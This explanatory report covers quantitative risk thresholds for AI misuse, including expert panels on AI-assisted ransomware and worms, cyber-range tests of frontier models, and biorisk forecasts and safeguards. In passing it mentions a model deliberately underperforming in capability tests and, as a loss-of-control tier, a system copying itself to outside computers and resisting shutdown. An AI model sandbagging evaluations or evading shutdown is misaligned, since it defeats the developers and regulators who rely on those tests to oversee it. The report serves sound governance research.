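Developers usually measure how many requests a model refuses, not how many criminals give up. Suppose the model refuses 90% of harmful requests, one answer is enough for the attacker, and each request has an independent chance of getting through. A group that can try 20 times then has an 88% chance of getting an answer, and the expected harm is $111 million, which is over the tolerance. If monitoring closes an account after three harmful requests and the group cannot open another, the chance falls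 to 27% and the expected harm to $69 million. Releasing the weights would make the model's help available to all 100 groups, raising the expected harm back to $120 million.

Suppose a second panel studies the same scenario and puts the overall success rate at level 3 at 7%. The expected harm is then $70 million, so the developer could release the model without any safeguard. The tolerance, baseline and formula are the same as before. The panels disagree only about how often a criminal group with the model would reach the backups, which the first panel puts at 60% and the second at 35%. Averaging their answers gives a success rate of 9.5% and an expected harm of $95 million, which also permits release, but only narrowly. It would be better to settle the disagreement, which the developer could do by having skilled testers attempt this one step on a copy of a company network, with and without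 the model.

A tolerance usually covers more than one scenario, so comparing one narrow scenario with the whole tolerance would allow too much risk. The $100 million figure could be this scenario's share of a larger tolerance. If attacks like these account for a quarter of the losses that a regulator wants to limit, an overall tolerance of $400 million would leave $100 million for them. Koessler and colleagues describe a similar allocation in American rules for rocket launches. Regulators used to limit the risk from each of three dangers (debris, toxic gas and blast) to 30 in a million, but later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. SaferAI has not solved this problem for AI. Its scenarios had to be very specific so that experts could estimate them, and as a result they do not add up to a figure for total risk.

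### Carrying the uncertainty through

The example used only best guesses, but experts also give ranges. SaferAI fits a probability distribution to each expert's range and combines the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation thousands of times with randomly drawn values. For the level 2 model, one draw might have 110 actors, two attempts each, 9% success and $6 million per success, for a harm of $119 million. Another might have 90 actors, two attempts each, 6% success and $4 million per success, for a harm of $43 million. Each draw takes all its values from one expert, so the simulation preserves the most harmful combinations, which occur when the same expert is pessimistic about several factors.

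If 3,000 of 10,000 draws exceed $100 million, there is a 30% chance that the expected harm exceeds the tolerance, even though multiplying the best guesses gave $80 million. Whether the level 2 model passes depends on how sure the decision-maker wants to be. If the rule requires 90% of the draws to fall within the tolerance, the model fails, and safeguards become necessary at a lower capability than the table suggested.

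*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends building this kind of margin into the thresholds. The memo reports on an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative meeting with experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. It proposes larger safety buffers where measurements are less exact, and larger still where the possible harm is more severe. This would give developers a reason to gather better evidence, since reducing the uncertainty would allow a smaller buffer.

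### Limits for rare catastrophes

Expected harm is an average over possible outcomes, so a small chance of an enormous loss can be hard to see in it. Suppose the level 1 model in the example also creates a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an attack that spreads to the power grid and costs $20 billion. This adds $20 million to the model's expected harm, bringing it to $80 million, the same as the level 2 model's if that model carries no such risk. The calculation treats the possible loss of the grid as equivalent to four additional ordinary ransomware attacks every year, although a country can absorb those attacks far more easily than the loss of its grid.

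A limit on the chance of exceeding a given loss distinguishes the two cases. Suppose the regulator allows at most a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of losses above $1 billion. The level 2 model passes because its losses would be exactly $1 billion even if all 200 ordinary attempts succeeded. The level 1 model has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of losses above $1 billion, which is ten times the limit, so it fails.

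One such limit is not enough, because it treats a $2 billion loss the same as a $200 billion loss and ignores smaller ones. Regulators in other industries therefore set limits for accidents of several sizes, often plotting them on an F/N diagram, which shows the yearly frequency *F* of accidents that kill *N* or more people. Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch nuclear rule, which allows a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for ten deaths, 1 in 10 million for a hundred, and 1 in a billion for a thousand. Each tenfold increase in deaths makes the limit a hundred times stricter. A rule based on expected deaths alone would make it only ten times stricter, so the Dutch rule gives extra weight to large accidents.

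SaferAI's simulation is not yet suited to testing limits of this kind. It accounts for the experts' uncertainty about averages but leaves out random variation from year to year. The 30% in the ransomware example is therefore the chance that average losses are above $100 million, not the chance that next year's losses will be. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* says the method probably underestimates total risk when a few extreme events cause much of the damage, and recommends modelling these events separately.

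### When the numbers fail

The experts at the Oxford meeting favoured numerical estimates where possible. They saw cybersecurity as a good candidate because organisations already record attacks, and because AI will probably help criminals exploit weak systems before well-defended ones, so small harms should give warning of larger ones. The formula fits other risks badly. If people lost control of an AI system, the outcomes could vary so widely that the harm per event would be almost impossible to estimate. Damage to fundamental rights may not be something that can be expressed as a number.

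For such cases, Caputo and colleagues recommend basing tiers on a small set of representative scenarios chosen by the organisers. A scenario that occurs in full defines the highest tier, and partial signs of it define lower ones. For loss of control, the highest tier might be a system that copies itself to outside computers and keeps running after its developer tries to shut it down. A lower tier might be a system that attempts to copy itself only in a test. If tiers can't be based on scenarios either, Caputo and colleagues recommend using capability thresholds.

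Scenario tiers specify when a developer should act, but not how strong its safeguards must be. The 71% limit in the ransomware example came from dividing one estimated harm by another, and a scenario description has no such figures. Someone therefore has to choose the safeguards by judgement, and the memo describes two ways to divide that responsibility between regulator and company. The regulator could set a risk budget and let the company choose any mix of safeguards that stays within it, which would encourage companies to develop cheaper and better ones. Or the regulator could prescribe particular safeguards for each tier. According to the memo, prescription may be better while knowledge of safeguards is poor, or if the regulator does not trust companies to balance cost against risk. Prescription also suits scenario tiers better because a risk budget needs numbers.

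Participants at the meeting also discussed whether a model's benefits should justify accepting some of its risk. Caputo and colleagues agree in principle, because withholding a useful model also does harm. But the benefits of AI are often spread thinly and hard to attribute to one model, and it is unclear how to compare a rise in national income with deaths in a terrorist attack. They would base the tiers on harm alone until the measurements improve.

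Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators attempted the comparison. The regulators calculated aviation's benefit per death, using company revenue to measure benefit, and applied the same ratio to shipping. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, since it might not reflect a scientific advance that many people use without paying the developer. Koessler and colleagues also want benefits considered when the threshold is defined. To account for the benefits of the model in the ransomware example, a regulator could set the tolerance at $130 million before the panel meets. If the regulator raises the tolerance to $130 million only after the panel has estimated $120 million, the tolerance no longer works as a limit.

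### Would it be better to ask experts for the total?

A commenter on SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* doubted that multiplying many small estimates is worth the effort. He suggested describing the new model to cybersecurity experts in detail and asking them directly for the median yearly damage. He expected this to produce a better estimate of total harm, especially when the experts know more about the model than its benchmark scores. He still wanted them to explain their reasoning so that others could check it. SaferAI's reply addresses him as Fabien, so he is probably Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher who had worked with Campos and colleagues on their risk management framework.

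His main argument was that the formula leaves out how attackers, defenders and governments respond. If AI makes an attack very profitable, the number of attacks may soar. If losses mount, companies will spend more on defence and governments may intervene. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws in their own software. An expert who gives a single figure can take all of this into account, at least roughly, but an expert who estimates the chance of completing one step of one attack cannot.

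Jakub Krys, who replied for SaferAI, said that experts in its workshops had found narrow questions easier to reason about. He also cited a standard textbook that refers to three studies in which breaking a question down led to better estimates. But he noted that the studies were old and might not apply to this kind of risk model, and he was unsure whether the improvement would remain once the estimates were multiplied together. His stronger argument was that a total does not show where the risk comes from. In the ransomware example, asking the panels directly for a total might have produced answers of $120 million and $70 million, without revealing that they disagreed about only one step, which the developer could test.

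Krys added that experts agree more readily on narrow questions. The commenter considered this a bad reason to prefer them, because experts who agree on every factor but would disagree about the total must disagree with how the organisers combined the factors, and the method hides this. Krys answered that some disagreement about totals comes from experts imagining different scenarios, and that narrow questions help to separate such misunderstandings from real differences. He conceded that this variety of scenarios might be useful, since averaging over them would cover more possibilities, but SaferAI had not tested this.

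Breaking the question down also helps because developers have an incentive to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving different steps to different assessors, for example one for acquiring a biological agent and another for releasing it. No assessor would then estimate the total that decides whether the model is released, which makes it harder to produce a low figure on purpose.

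SaferAI hopes to use both approaches and compare the results, but when the exchange took place it had lacked the time to do so and the money to pay enough experts. The comparison would be useful even with one expert. If her factors multiply to $80 million but she estimates the total at $200 million, she probably expects something that the formula omits, and the organisers can ask her what it is.

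SaferAI's broader defence of its method draws on the 1975 US Reactor Safety Study, the first large-scale attempt to calculate the probability of a reactor disaster. Critics attacked the study's figures, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had shown that much of the risk came from seemingly minor failures, and the Three Mile Island accident began with such failures that same year. The rough numbers were useful because engineers had to write down their assumptions to produce them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, also takes inspiration from the study, but notes that nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, while nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system.

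### Independent factors and static defences

The formula also assumes that changing one factor doesn't affect the others. This is doubtful for the number of actors and the chance of success, because better odds should attract more criminals. If the 8% success rate at level 2 attracted 30 more groups, the expected harm would rise from $80 million to $104 million, and a model that had passed would fail.

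Krys agreed that this assumption limits the method. Statistical techniques can link the factors, but experts must estimate each link, and a poor estimate might distort the result more than leaving the link out. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes setting thresholds with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of connected quantities in which the probability of each depends on the ones that feed into it. SaferAI already uses a simple version, but it doesn't link success to the number of actors. Jackson and colleagues see the explicit links as one of the main advantages of such networks, and the difficulty of getting reliable figures from experts as one of the main obstacles.

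If a model deliberately underperforms in tests, or the testers fail to bring out its full ability, every estimate that depends on the test score will be too low. In the ransomware example, a level 3 model that scored as level 2 would cause $120 million of harm, but the estimate would be $80 million. SaferAI's risk models leave out the chance of such an error, which SaferAI expects would outweigh every other source of uncertainty if it were included.

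SaferAI's risk models can push the estimate in the opposite direction because they hold defences constant while attackers gain better AI, even though defenders can use the same tools. If better defences cut the success rate at level 3 from 12% to 9%, the expected harm would be $90 million and the AI model would pass without safeguards. Krys said that being static is probably the risk models' biggest drawback for now, though he was not confident that asking for the total would handle it better. But a developer can't assume that defences will improve in time. SaferAI expects small operators of critical infrastructure, for example, to adopt new AI more slowly than their attackers.

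## What have expert panels concluded about AI-assisted cyberattacks?

SaferAI tried its method with two panels of cybersecurity experts in 2025. One estimated a single step of an attack, and the other a whole ransomware scenario. Both expected AI to help criminals more as it improved, but their members disagreed widely about how much. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) surveyed a third panel, which thought AI could multiply the expected damage from computer worms. The best models of late 2026 have almost certainly passed the top of the scale that SaferAI's panels used, so it is unclear how far those estimates still apply.

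### The Cybench pilot

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* describes a pilot study in which SaferAI's first panel met online for two hours. In the panel's scenario, a criminal group sends tailored fraudulent emails to one of America's largest companies, installs malware on its systems, and steals data or demands a ransom. The experts estimated only the chance that the group would create the malware successfully. They had to assume that the emails had worked and that the group had full access to an AI model, whatever its safeguards. Their baseline was a 25% chance of success without AI, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study.

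SaferAI specified the model's capability using Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles that rates each puzzle's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. SaferAI picked five puzzles, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest puzzle its model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read about the puzzle and write an estimate, five minutes to discuss it, and two and a half to revise.

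SaferAI invited twenty experts, of whom eleven accepted and seven answered every question. It then excluded the answers of two people who had misread the question. The figures for the harder puzzles come from only five experts.

The panel put the chance of success at 30% to 35% with the models of the time, which could solve most puzzles that took up to about half an hour, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. The second estimate involves some extrapolation, because the experts never saw the four hardest puzzles, one of which took the fastest team 24 hours. SaferAI had left out those four as less relevant to malware.

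Everyone saw the puzzles in order of difficulty, and some participants said afterwards that they had felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. This bias would make risk appear to rise faster with benchmark scores than the experts believed. But it didn't fully determine their answers, because two of the five lowered their estimates between the second puzzle and the third. One of them explained that the third was more tedious than creative. Organisers could easily measure the bias by giving each expert the puzzles in a different random order.

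### Two readings of the same evidence

SaferAI split the experts into two discussion groups and put colleagues from the same organisation in different ones. The groups worked through the same material separately. These are the final estimates of the five experts who remained throughout:

| Fastest human team's time | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) | Mean of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
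| 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% | 58% |

Both groups accepted that the model could solve the puzzle, but they disagreed about what this proved. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, and that a model able to solve hard puzzles would make up for this. It also thought the harder puzzles came close to the conditions of real malware development. Group B argued that real malware development involves many connected problems at once, unlike an isolated puzzle, and that few people know how to use a model effectively for such work.

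The mean of 58% for the hardest puzzle does not represent anyone's opinion, since the closest individual estimates were 38% and 70%. The median is 70%, but it would have been 38% if one member of group A had agreed with group B.

Suppose a regulator requires safeguards once a model raises the group's chance of success to 50%, twice the baseline. With straight lines drawn between the estimates, group A's average reaches 50% when a model can solve puzzles of a little over three hours. The average of all five experts reaches it at about four hours and twenty minutes. Group B's average never reaches it, so by its estimates, solving these puzzles would never trigger the requirement.

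Discussion may have pushed the groups further apart. For the four-hour puzzle, the first private estimates were 40% to 60% in group A and 32% to 35% in group B, so the closest members were five points apart. After the discussion, that gap was 22 points, mainly because one member of group A had moved from 40% to 55%. On the last puzzle, a member of group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think more about whether the puzzle resembled a real network and less about whether it was hard. The groups might have ended up closer if they had heard each other's reasons, and a joint session could easily have tested this.

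SaferAI concluded that building more puzzles of this kind would not help, because the experts were mainly uncertain about what the puzzles indicate. It recommended tests closer to real attacks, including experiments that measure uplift directly.

### A full ransomware scenario

The second study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, contains nine risk models. The attackers range from amateurs who send fraudulent invoices to a state agency that steals weapons designs. Human experts estimated the effects of AI in only one model, in which criminal groups of about ten people attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware. SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and nine accepted. They followed the IDEA procedure and held their discussion in an online workshop. The work on this one scenario took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

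In the baseline, ten such groups each make 200 attacks a year, 6.4% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. The expected yearly loss is therefore about $102 million. The experts estimated how these factors would change as a model solved harder tasks from Cybench or from BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

The human experts' estimates of expected losses rose steadily with the difficulty of the tasks a model could solve, and more steeply for BountyBench than for Cybench. BountyBench may be a better guide to real attacks, or SaferAI may have chosen tasks from it that covered a wider range of difficulty. The estimates also became more uncertain as the losses grew.

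The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups or the damage per attack, than about the probability of completing each step. Harder tasks widened the disagreement about quantities but had little effect on the disagreement about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. If a step already succeeds 80% of the time, AI can raise that rate by at most a quarter, but it could multiply the number of groups by ten.

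The workshop discussion suggests another reason: the quantities depend on things that no hacking benchmark measures. Some experts doubted that AI would bring in many new groups, because established ransomware operations expect their partners to pay a deposit, and victims take a threat seriously only from a group with a reputation. Others expected newcomers to manage without the established operations. AI could save existing groups a lot of technical work, but they might still limit their attacks to avoid attracting attention. The experts also disagreed about whether a model that is good at programming would be any good at negotiating a ransom.

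Some individual answers were odd. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they overlooked it, and another gave the same estimate for every level of capability. SaferAI also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as they might if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38, but for one expert it was 0.08, so this expert was about as confident when disagreeing with the group as when agreeing with it.

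### Simulated experts

Nine panels like this would have been slow and expensive, so SaferAI used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to estimate the effects of AI in the other eight scenarios. It gave the model five professional roles, such as malware analyst and threat intelligence analyst, and collected estimates from each. It also collected estimates from these simulated experts for the ransomware scenario to compare with the human panel's.

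The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When SaferAI multiplied the factors together, the human panel's estimate of the increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated panel's. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task, which was inconsistent because SaferAI had told them that the hypothetical model could do all the easier tasks too.

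For the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts estimated a most likely yearly loss of $103 million with the AI of late 2025 and $196 million with a model that could solve both benchmarks. The 90% range for the second figure ran from $30 million to $2.9 billion, a nearly hundredfold difference.

The AI of late 2025 raised expected losses above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected losses fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average by removing some of the rare, very large losses, so the decrease may be weak evidence about the effect of AI.

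SaferAI advises against using the exact figures for decisions at this stage. It considers them more useful for comparisons, such as ranking which defences to improve first. But comparisons between scenarios could be misleading if the simulated experts' ranges were distorted more in some than in others.

### The panel on computer worms

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) studied programs that spread between computers on their own and destroy data. They estimate that one such worm, NotPetya, caused about $10 billion in damage in 2017. With the Forecasting Research Institute, they surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters with exceptional track records, and received 17 to 21 responses per round.

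The scenario defined the AI's capability by its effect on people rather than by a benchmark score. Respondents assumed a study had found that frontier AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone for three months, to build the powerful exploits that highly damaging worms need. They also assumed that the model's weights were public and that it had no safeguards. Under these conditions, the median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

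Halstead and Righetti used both approaches that Krys and his commenter had debated. They built a risk model from attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the damage they could cause, and also asked respondents to estimate the total risk directly. The risk model implied an extra $1 billion to $10 billion of expected damage a year from the first major worm, and the direct estimates implied that risk would rise roughly three- to fivefold.

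Respondents broadly agreed about the size of the total risk but disagreed sharply about some of the factors, such as how willing states would be to release a worm. Krys reported the opposite from SaferAI's workshops, where experts agreed more readily on narrow questions. The respondents' estimates of total risk may have been closer together because all of them had read a draft of the report.

This was the only one of the three panels to compare ways of releasing a model. It considered two alternatives to publishing the weights immediately: keeping the model on the developer's servers with safeguards, or giving trusted defenders access four months before publishing the weights. The median expert and the median forecaster thought both alternatives would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed about how much. Some noted that safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers, and several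 doubted that four months would be long enough for defenders.

### Harder tests in 2026

When SaferAI ran its calculations in October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve 55% of the Cybench puzzles its developer had tested it on. The best score on the hardest version of BountyBench, in which a model must find the flaws itself, was 12.5%.

Progress since then has been faster than expected. The UK's AI Security Institute tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take human experts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated it was doubling every eight months. The institute cut the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. Even at 4.7 months per doubling, models that could complete half-hour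 tasks in late 2024 would have reached five-and-a-half-hour tasks, the top of the pilot's scale, about sixteen months later, in spring 2026. The comparison is rough because Cybench uses the time of the fastest human team.

The institute also builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model must carry out an attack from beginning to end. A newer version of Mythos completed every range the institute had at the time, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The institute's next range, Zero Energy, simulates a company network that had passed a security review and had no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports tests of three OpenAI models on this range with their cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, but GPT-6.2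 Astra broke in on all twelve attempts without human help. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute had expected the range to remain unbeaten "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

These results weaken group B's reasons for its low estimates in the Cybench pilot. Its members had argued that solving isolated puzzles is weak evidence of an ability to handle many connected problems, but Zero Energy required Astra to handle connected problems. They had also argued that few people can use a model effectively, but Astra worked alone. Still, the results don't establish that group A's figures are correct. Zero Energy had no security team to detect and stop an intruder, and Thesis9 notes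 that a setup error gave Astra a head start. The panel also estimated a criminal group's chance of creating malware, which the range did not measure directly.

Models still fail many of the challenges in other tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest level, elite.

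### When models pass the top of the scale

The hardest task covered by the pilot's estimates is a puzzle that took the fastest human team five and a half hours. Any model that can solve this puzzle gets the same average estimate, 58%, whether it barely solves it or can also break into Zero Energy every time.

The scale's ceiling may not matter if models pass the 50% limit before reaching it. By group A's estimates, every model at the top of the scale has passed the limit and needs safeguards, although the estimates cannot show how much stronger the safeguards must be for a more capable model. By group B's estimates, a model at the top brings the chance of success to only 38%, so the developer can't tell whether a stronger model would pass 50%.

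Extending the trend beyond the hardest task would be unreliable, especially for a full scenario. As the probability of completing each step approaches 100%, harm can increase further only through more attackers, more attempts or greater damage. SaferAI's nine experts disagreed most about these quantities, and their disagreement was already growing as the tasks got harder.

A new panel could use a harder test, but models keep improving while the experts work. At one doubling every 4.7 months, the length of the tasks that models can complete grows by about 30% during an eight-week study. Simulated experts would be much faster, and *Scalable Delphi* notes that organisers rarely have the budget to reconvene a human panel when someone challenges an assumption. But SaferAI's simulated experts fell furthest below the human ones on the hardest tasks, which a new panel would have to cover.

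A harder test also needs a reliable order of difficulty. SaferAI asks experts to assume that a model able to solve one task can solve all the easier ones, but real models are less consistent. GPT-6 Astra did better on FrontierCyber's hard challenges than on its medium ones. On BountyBench, the best system in 2025 found five of 47 flaws, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. SaferAI had to convert this result into a single level, and it treated the system as able to find the 14 easiest flaws.

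Halstead and Righetti's definition avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on a particular set of tasks. But checking whether a model meets it would require a three-month study with human hackers, and newer models might appear before the study ended. The median expert in their survey expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Now that Mythos has arrived, Halstead and Righetti consider both dates conservative. They find it hard to rule out that a model as capable as Mythos would already qualify if its weights were public and it had no safeguards. The respondents' estimates of the damage could still be right, because they assume AI has reached this level, regardless of when that happens.

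Data on actual losses are unlikely to show which estimates were right. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* calculates that a 20% increase caused by AI could add about $100 billion a year if cybercrime already costs nearly $500 billion. So many attacks go unreported, and definitions of cybercrime vary so much, that the available data could not directly reveal even an increase of that size.

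## What have expert panels concluded about biological misuse and the safeguards against it?

Panels on biological misuse have even fewer past attacks to learn from than panels on cybercrime. The largest panel estimated that a model that matched leading virologists at solving laboratory problems would make a human-caused epidemic about five times as likely, and that safeguards could remove most of the increase. OpenAI's o3 reached that level within months. But novices who used o3 and other models in a real laboratory finished the main tasks no more often than novices who had only the internet.

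### The 2025 forecasting study

The Forecasting Research Institute convened a panel of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 2025). Of the experts, 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

Participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They also considered 13 scenarios in which AI had shown a particular capability. In one, tests in early 2026 showed AI matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3% without assuming any of these capabilities and at 1.5% in this scenario. Some of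 the other capabilities raised the estimate by a similar amount, and superforecasters gave similar estimates to the experts.

For someone who accepts both medians, the increase is 1.2 percentage points. An epidemic counts only if it kills at least 100,000 people, so the increase amounts to at least 1,200 extra expected deaths a year, and probably many more, since an epidemic can kill millions.

However, 1.5% is not the risk from releasing one model that passes the test. If AI matches top virologists by early 2026, it is probably advancing quickly in other ways too, and the experts' estimate may include the dangers of those advances. A developer deciding on a release needs to compare the same world with and without its model.

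The medians also look inconsistent with each other. In another scenario, AI had enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise a live influenza virus, and the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. The median was higher for success on a written test, though that is much weaker evidence of danger. The gap is small enough to be noise, but it is a reason not to rank capabilities by these estimates.

### What the safeguard estimate covers

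The experts also estimated how far safeguards could reduce the risk, which a developer needs to know before a conditional release. In the scenario where AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, a package of safeguards lowered the median expert's estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline. In a milder scenario, where AI had enabled 10% of non-experts to do so, the package again brought the estimated risk close to the baseline.

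Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* lists two measures in its key findings: protection against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training) and mandatory screening by companies that make synthetic DNA. The fuller description later adds a third, a requirement that frontier models keep their weights closed.

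| Measure in the package | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| Protection against jailbreaks | Each developer, for its own models |
| Closed weights for frontier models | Every frontier developer, under a general requirement |
| Screening of customers and orders by DNA suppliers | Governments of major economies, and the suppliers |

A single developer can put the first measure in place for its own models and keep their weights closed, but it can't stop a rival from publishing weights. Screening depends on legislators. When TIME covered the study in July 2025, suppliers had no legal duty to check the sequences customers ordered. The Belfer Center at Harvard recommends compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders in the United States, including those from private companies.

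The 0.4% estimate therefore applies only if governments, DNA suppliers and every frontier developer have acted. A developer that protected its own model against jailbreaks and then gave 0.4% as the remaining risk would be counting other people's safeguards, some of which might not exist. A regulator could avoid this by allowing release only once all the safeguards were in force. Or it could ask a panel to estimate the risk given the developer's own safeguards and the laws and rival models that actually exist. Either way, the regulator would have to specify how well the jailbreak protection must work, because otherwise protection that often fails could still qualify.

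Unlike the other measures, screening still works after someone has stripped the protections from an open model, because it applies to everyone who places an order, whichever model they used.

### The missed forecast

The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME, and most participants expected AI to match the top team of virologists only after 2030. In April 2025, researchers at SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, reported that o3 already matched such a team. *AI and Biological Risk* reports that o3 scored 43.8%, better than 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own areas. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI has probably also met a second of the 13 conditions, which is strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

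This was an error about capabilities, and a test exposed it within weeks. Nobody has tested the separate estimate of harm, and even the events of 2028 will provide little evidence about it. If the true risk that year is 1.5%, there is still a 98.5% chance that no such epidemic happens.

TIME combined the two results and reported that current AI could make human-caused pandemics five times more likely. This assumes that the experts would have kept their 1.5% estimate after seeing which system passed the test. They might have changed it, because someone who thought the result was years away may have imagined a system far more useful in a laboratory than o3. The institute planned to survey the same experts again to find out.

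A later survey by the institute suggests that people do not simply move to the higher figure. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists some months after o3's result. The median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage with fewer deaths. The comparison is loose because the second panel had a different mix of members, and some may have expected safeguards to hold.

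### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Reuel, Casper and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, argue that judging whether AI increases biological risk requires a sound account of how the harm would occur and a robust way to test it. A written virology test does little to show whether a beginner could do the work. Active Site, a non-profit, tested this directly in summer 2025.

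In the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of the time, including o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted a series of tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

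Parry and colleagues had asked their panel to predict these results.

| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists knew the most about the work but made the least accurate forecasts, possibly because specialists forget how hard it was to learn. But this is a single result from small groups, and anyone inclined to give low numbers would have scored well. Hong and colleagues also overestimated success when they planned the trial, assuming rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

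Because so few people succeeded, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and people with AI tended to get further through each task. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large uplift for novices using mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

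The results changed the panel's estimates only slightly. Of the 65 members who answered a second survey after seeing them, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The members had also considered a future trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it. Their median estimate of the risk only roughly doubled, to 0.7%, despite the fivefold uplift. Laboratory skill is one of several obstacles, and a person who has it must also want to cause an epidemic and avoid being caught.

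These estimates show that the choice of evidence can determine whether a model needs extra safeguards. Suppose a regulator requires them once the estimated yearly risk exceeds 0.5%. The model o3 would need them if the rule relied on the virology test and the first panel's estimate of 1.5%, but not if it relied on the laboratory trial and the second panel's estimate of 0.2%. The regulator should choose the kind of evidence in advance, as with the rule for combining estimates.

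Anthropic had already tightened its safeguards based on a different kind of evidence. The Effective Altruism Forum post *how to solve ai biosecurity* reports that Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance on relevant tasks 2.53-fold in trials published in May 2025, which was enough to trigger the company's stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections. Participants in the Active Site trial could also use Opus 4, but that trial had not begun when Anthropic made its decision, so its result doesn't make the decision a mistake.

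### The spread behind the medians

Respondents to Parry and colleagues' first survey disagreed widely around the median of 0.3%. A quarter put the risk at 0.005% (one in 20,000) or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, so the middle half of the estimates spanned a 200-fold range. At least a quarter of the panel would have put the risk above the example's 0.5% limit before learning anything about the trial.

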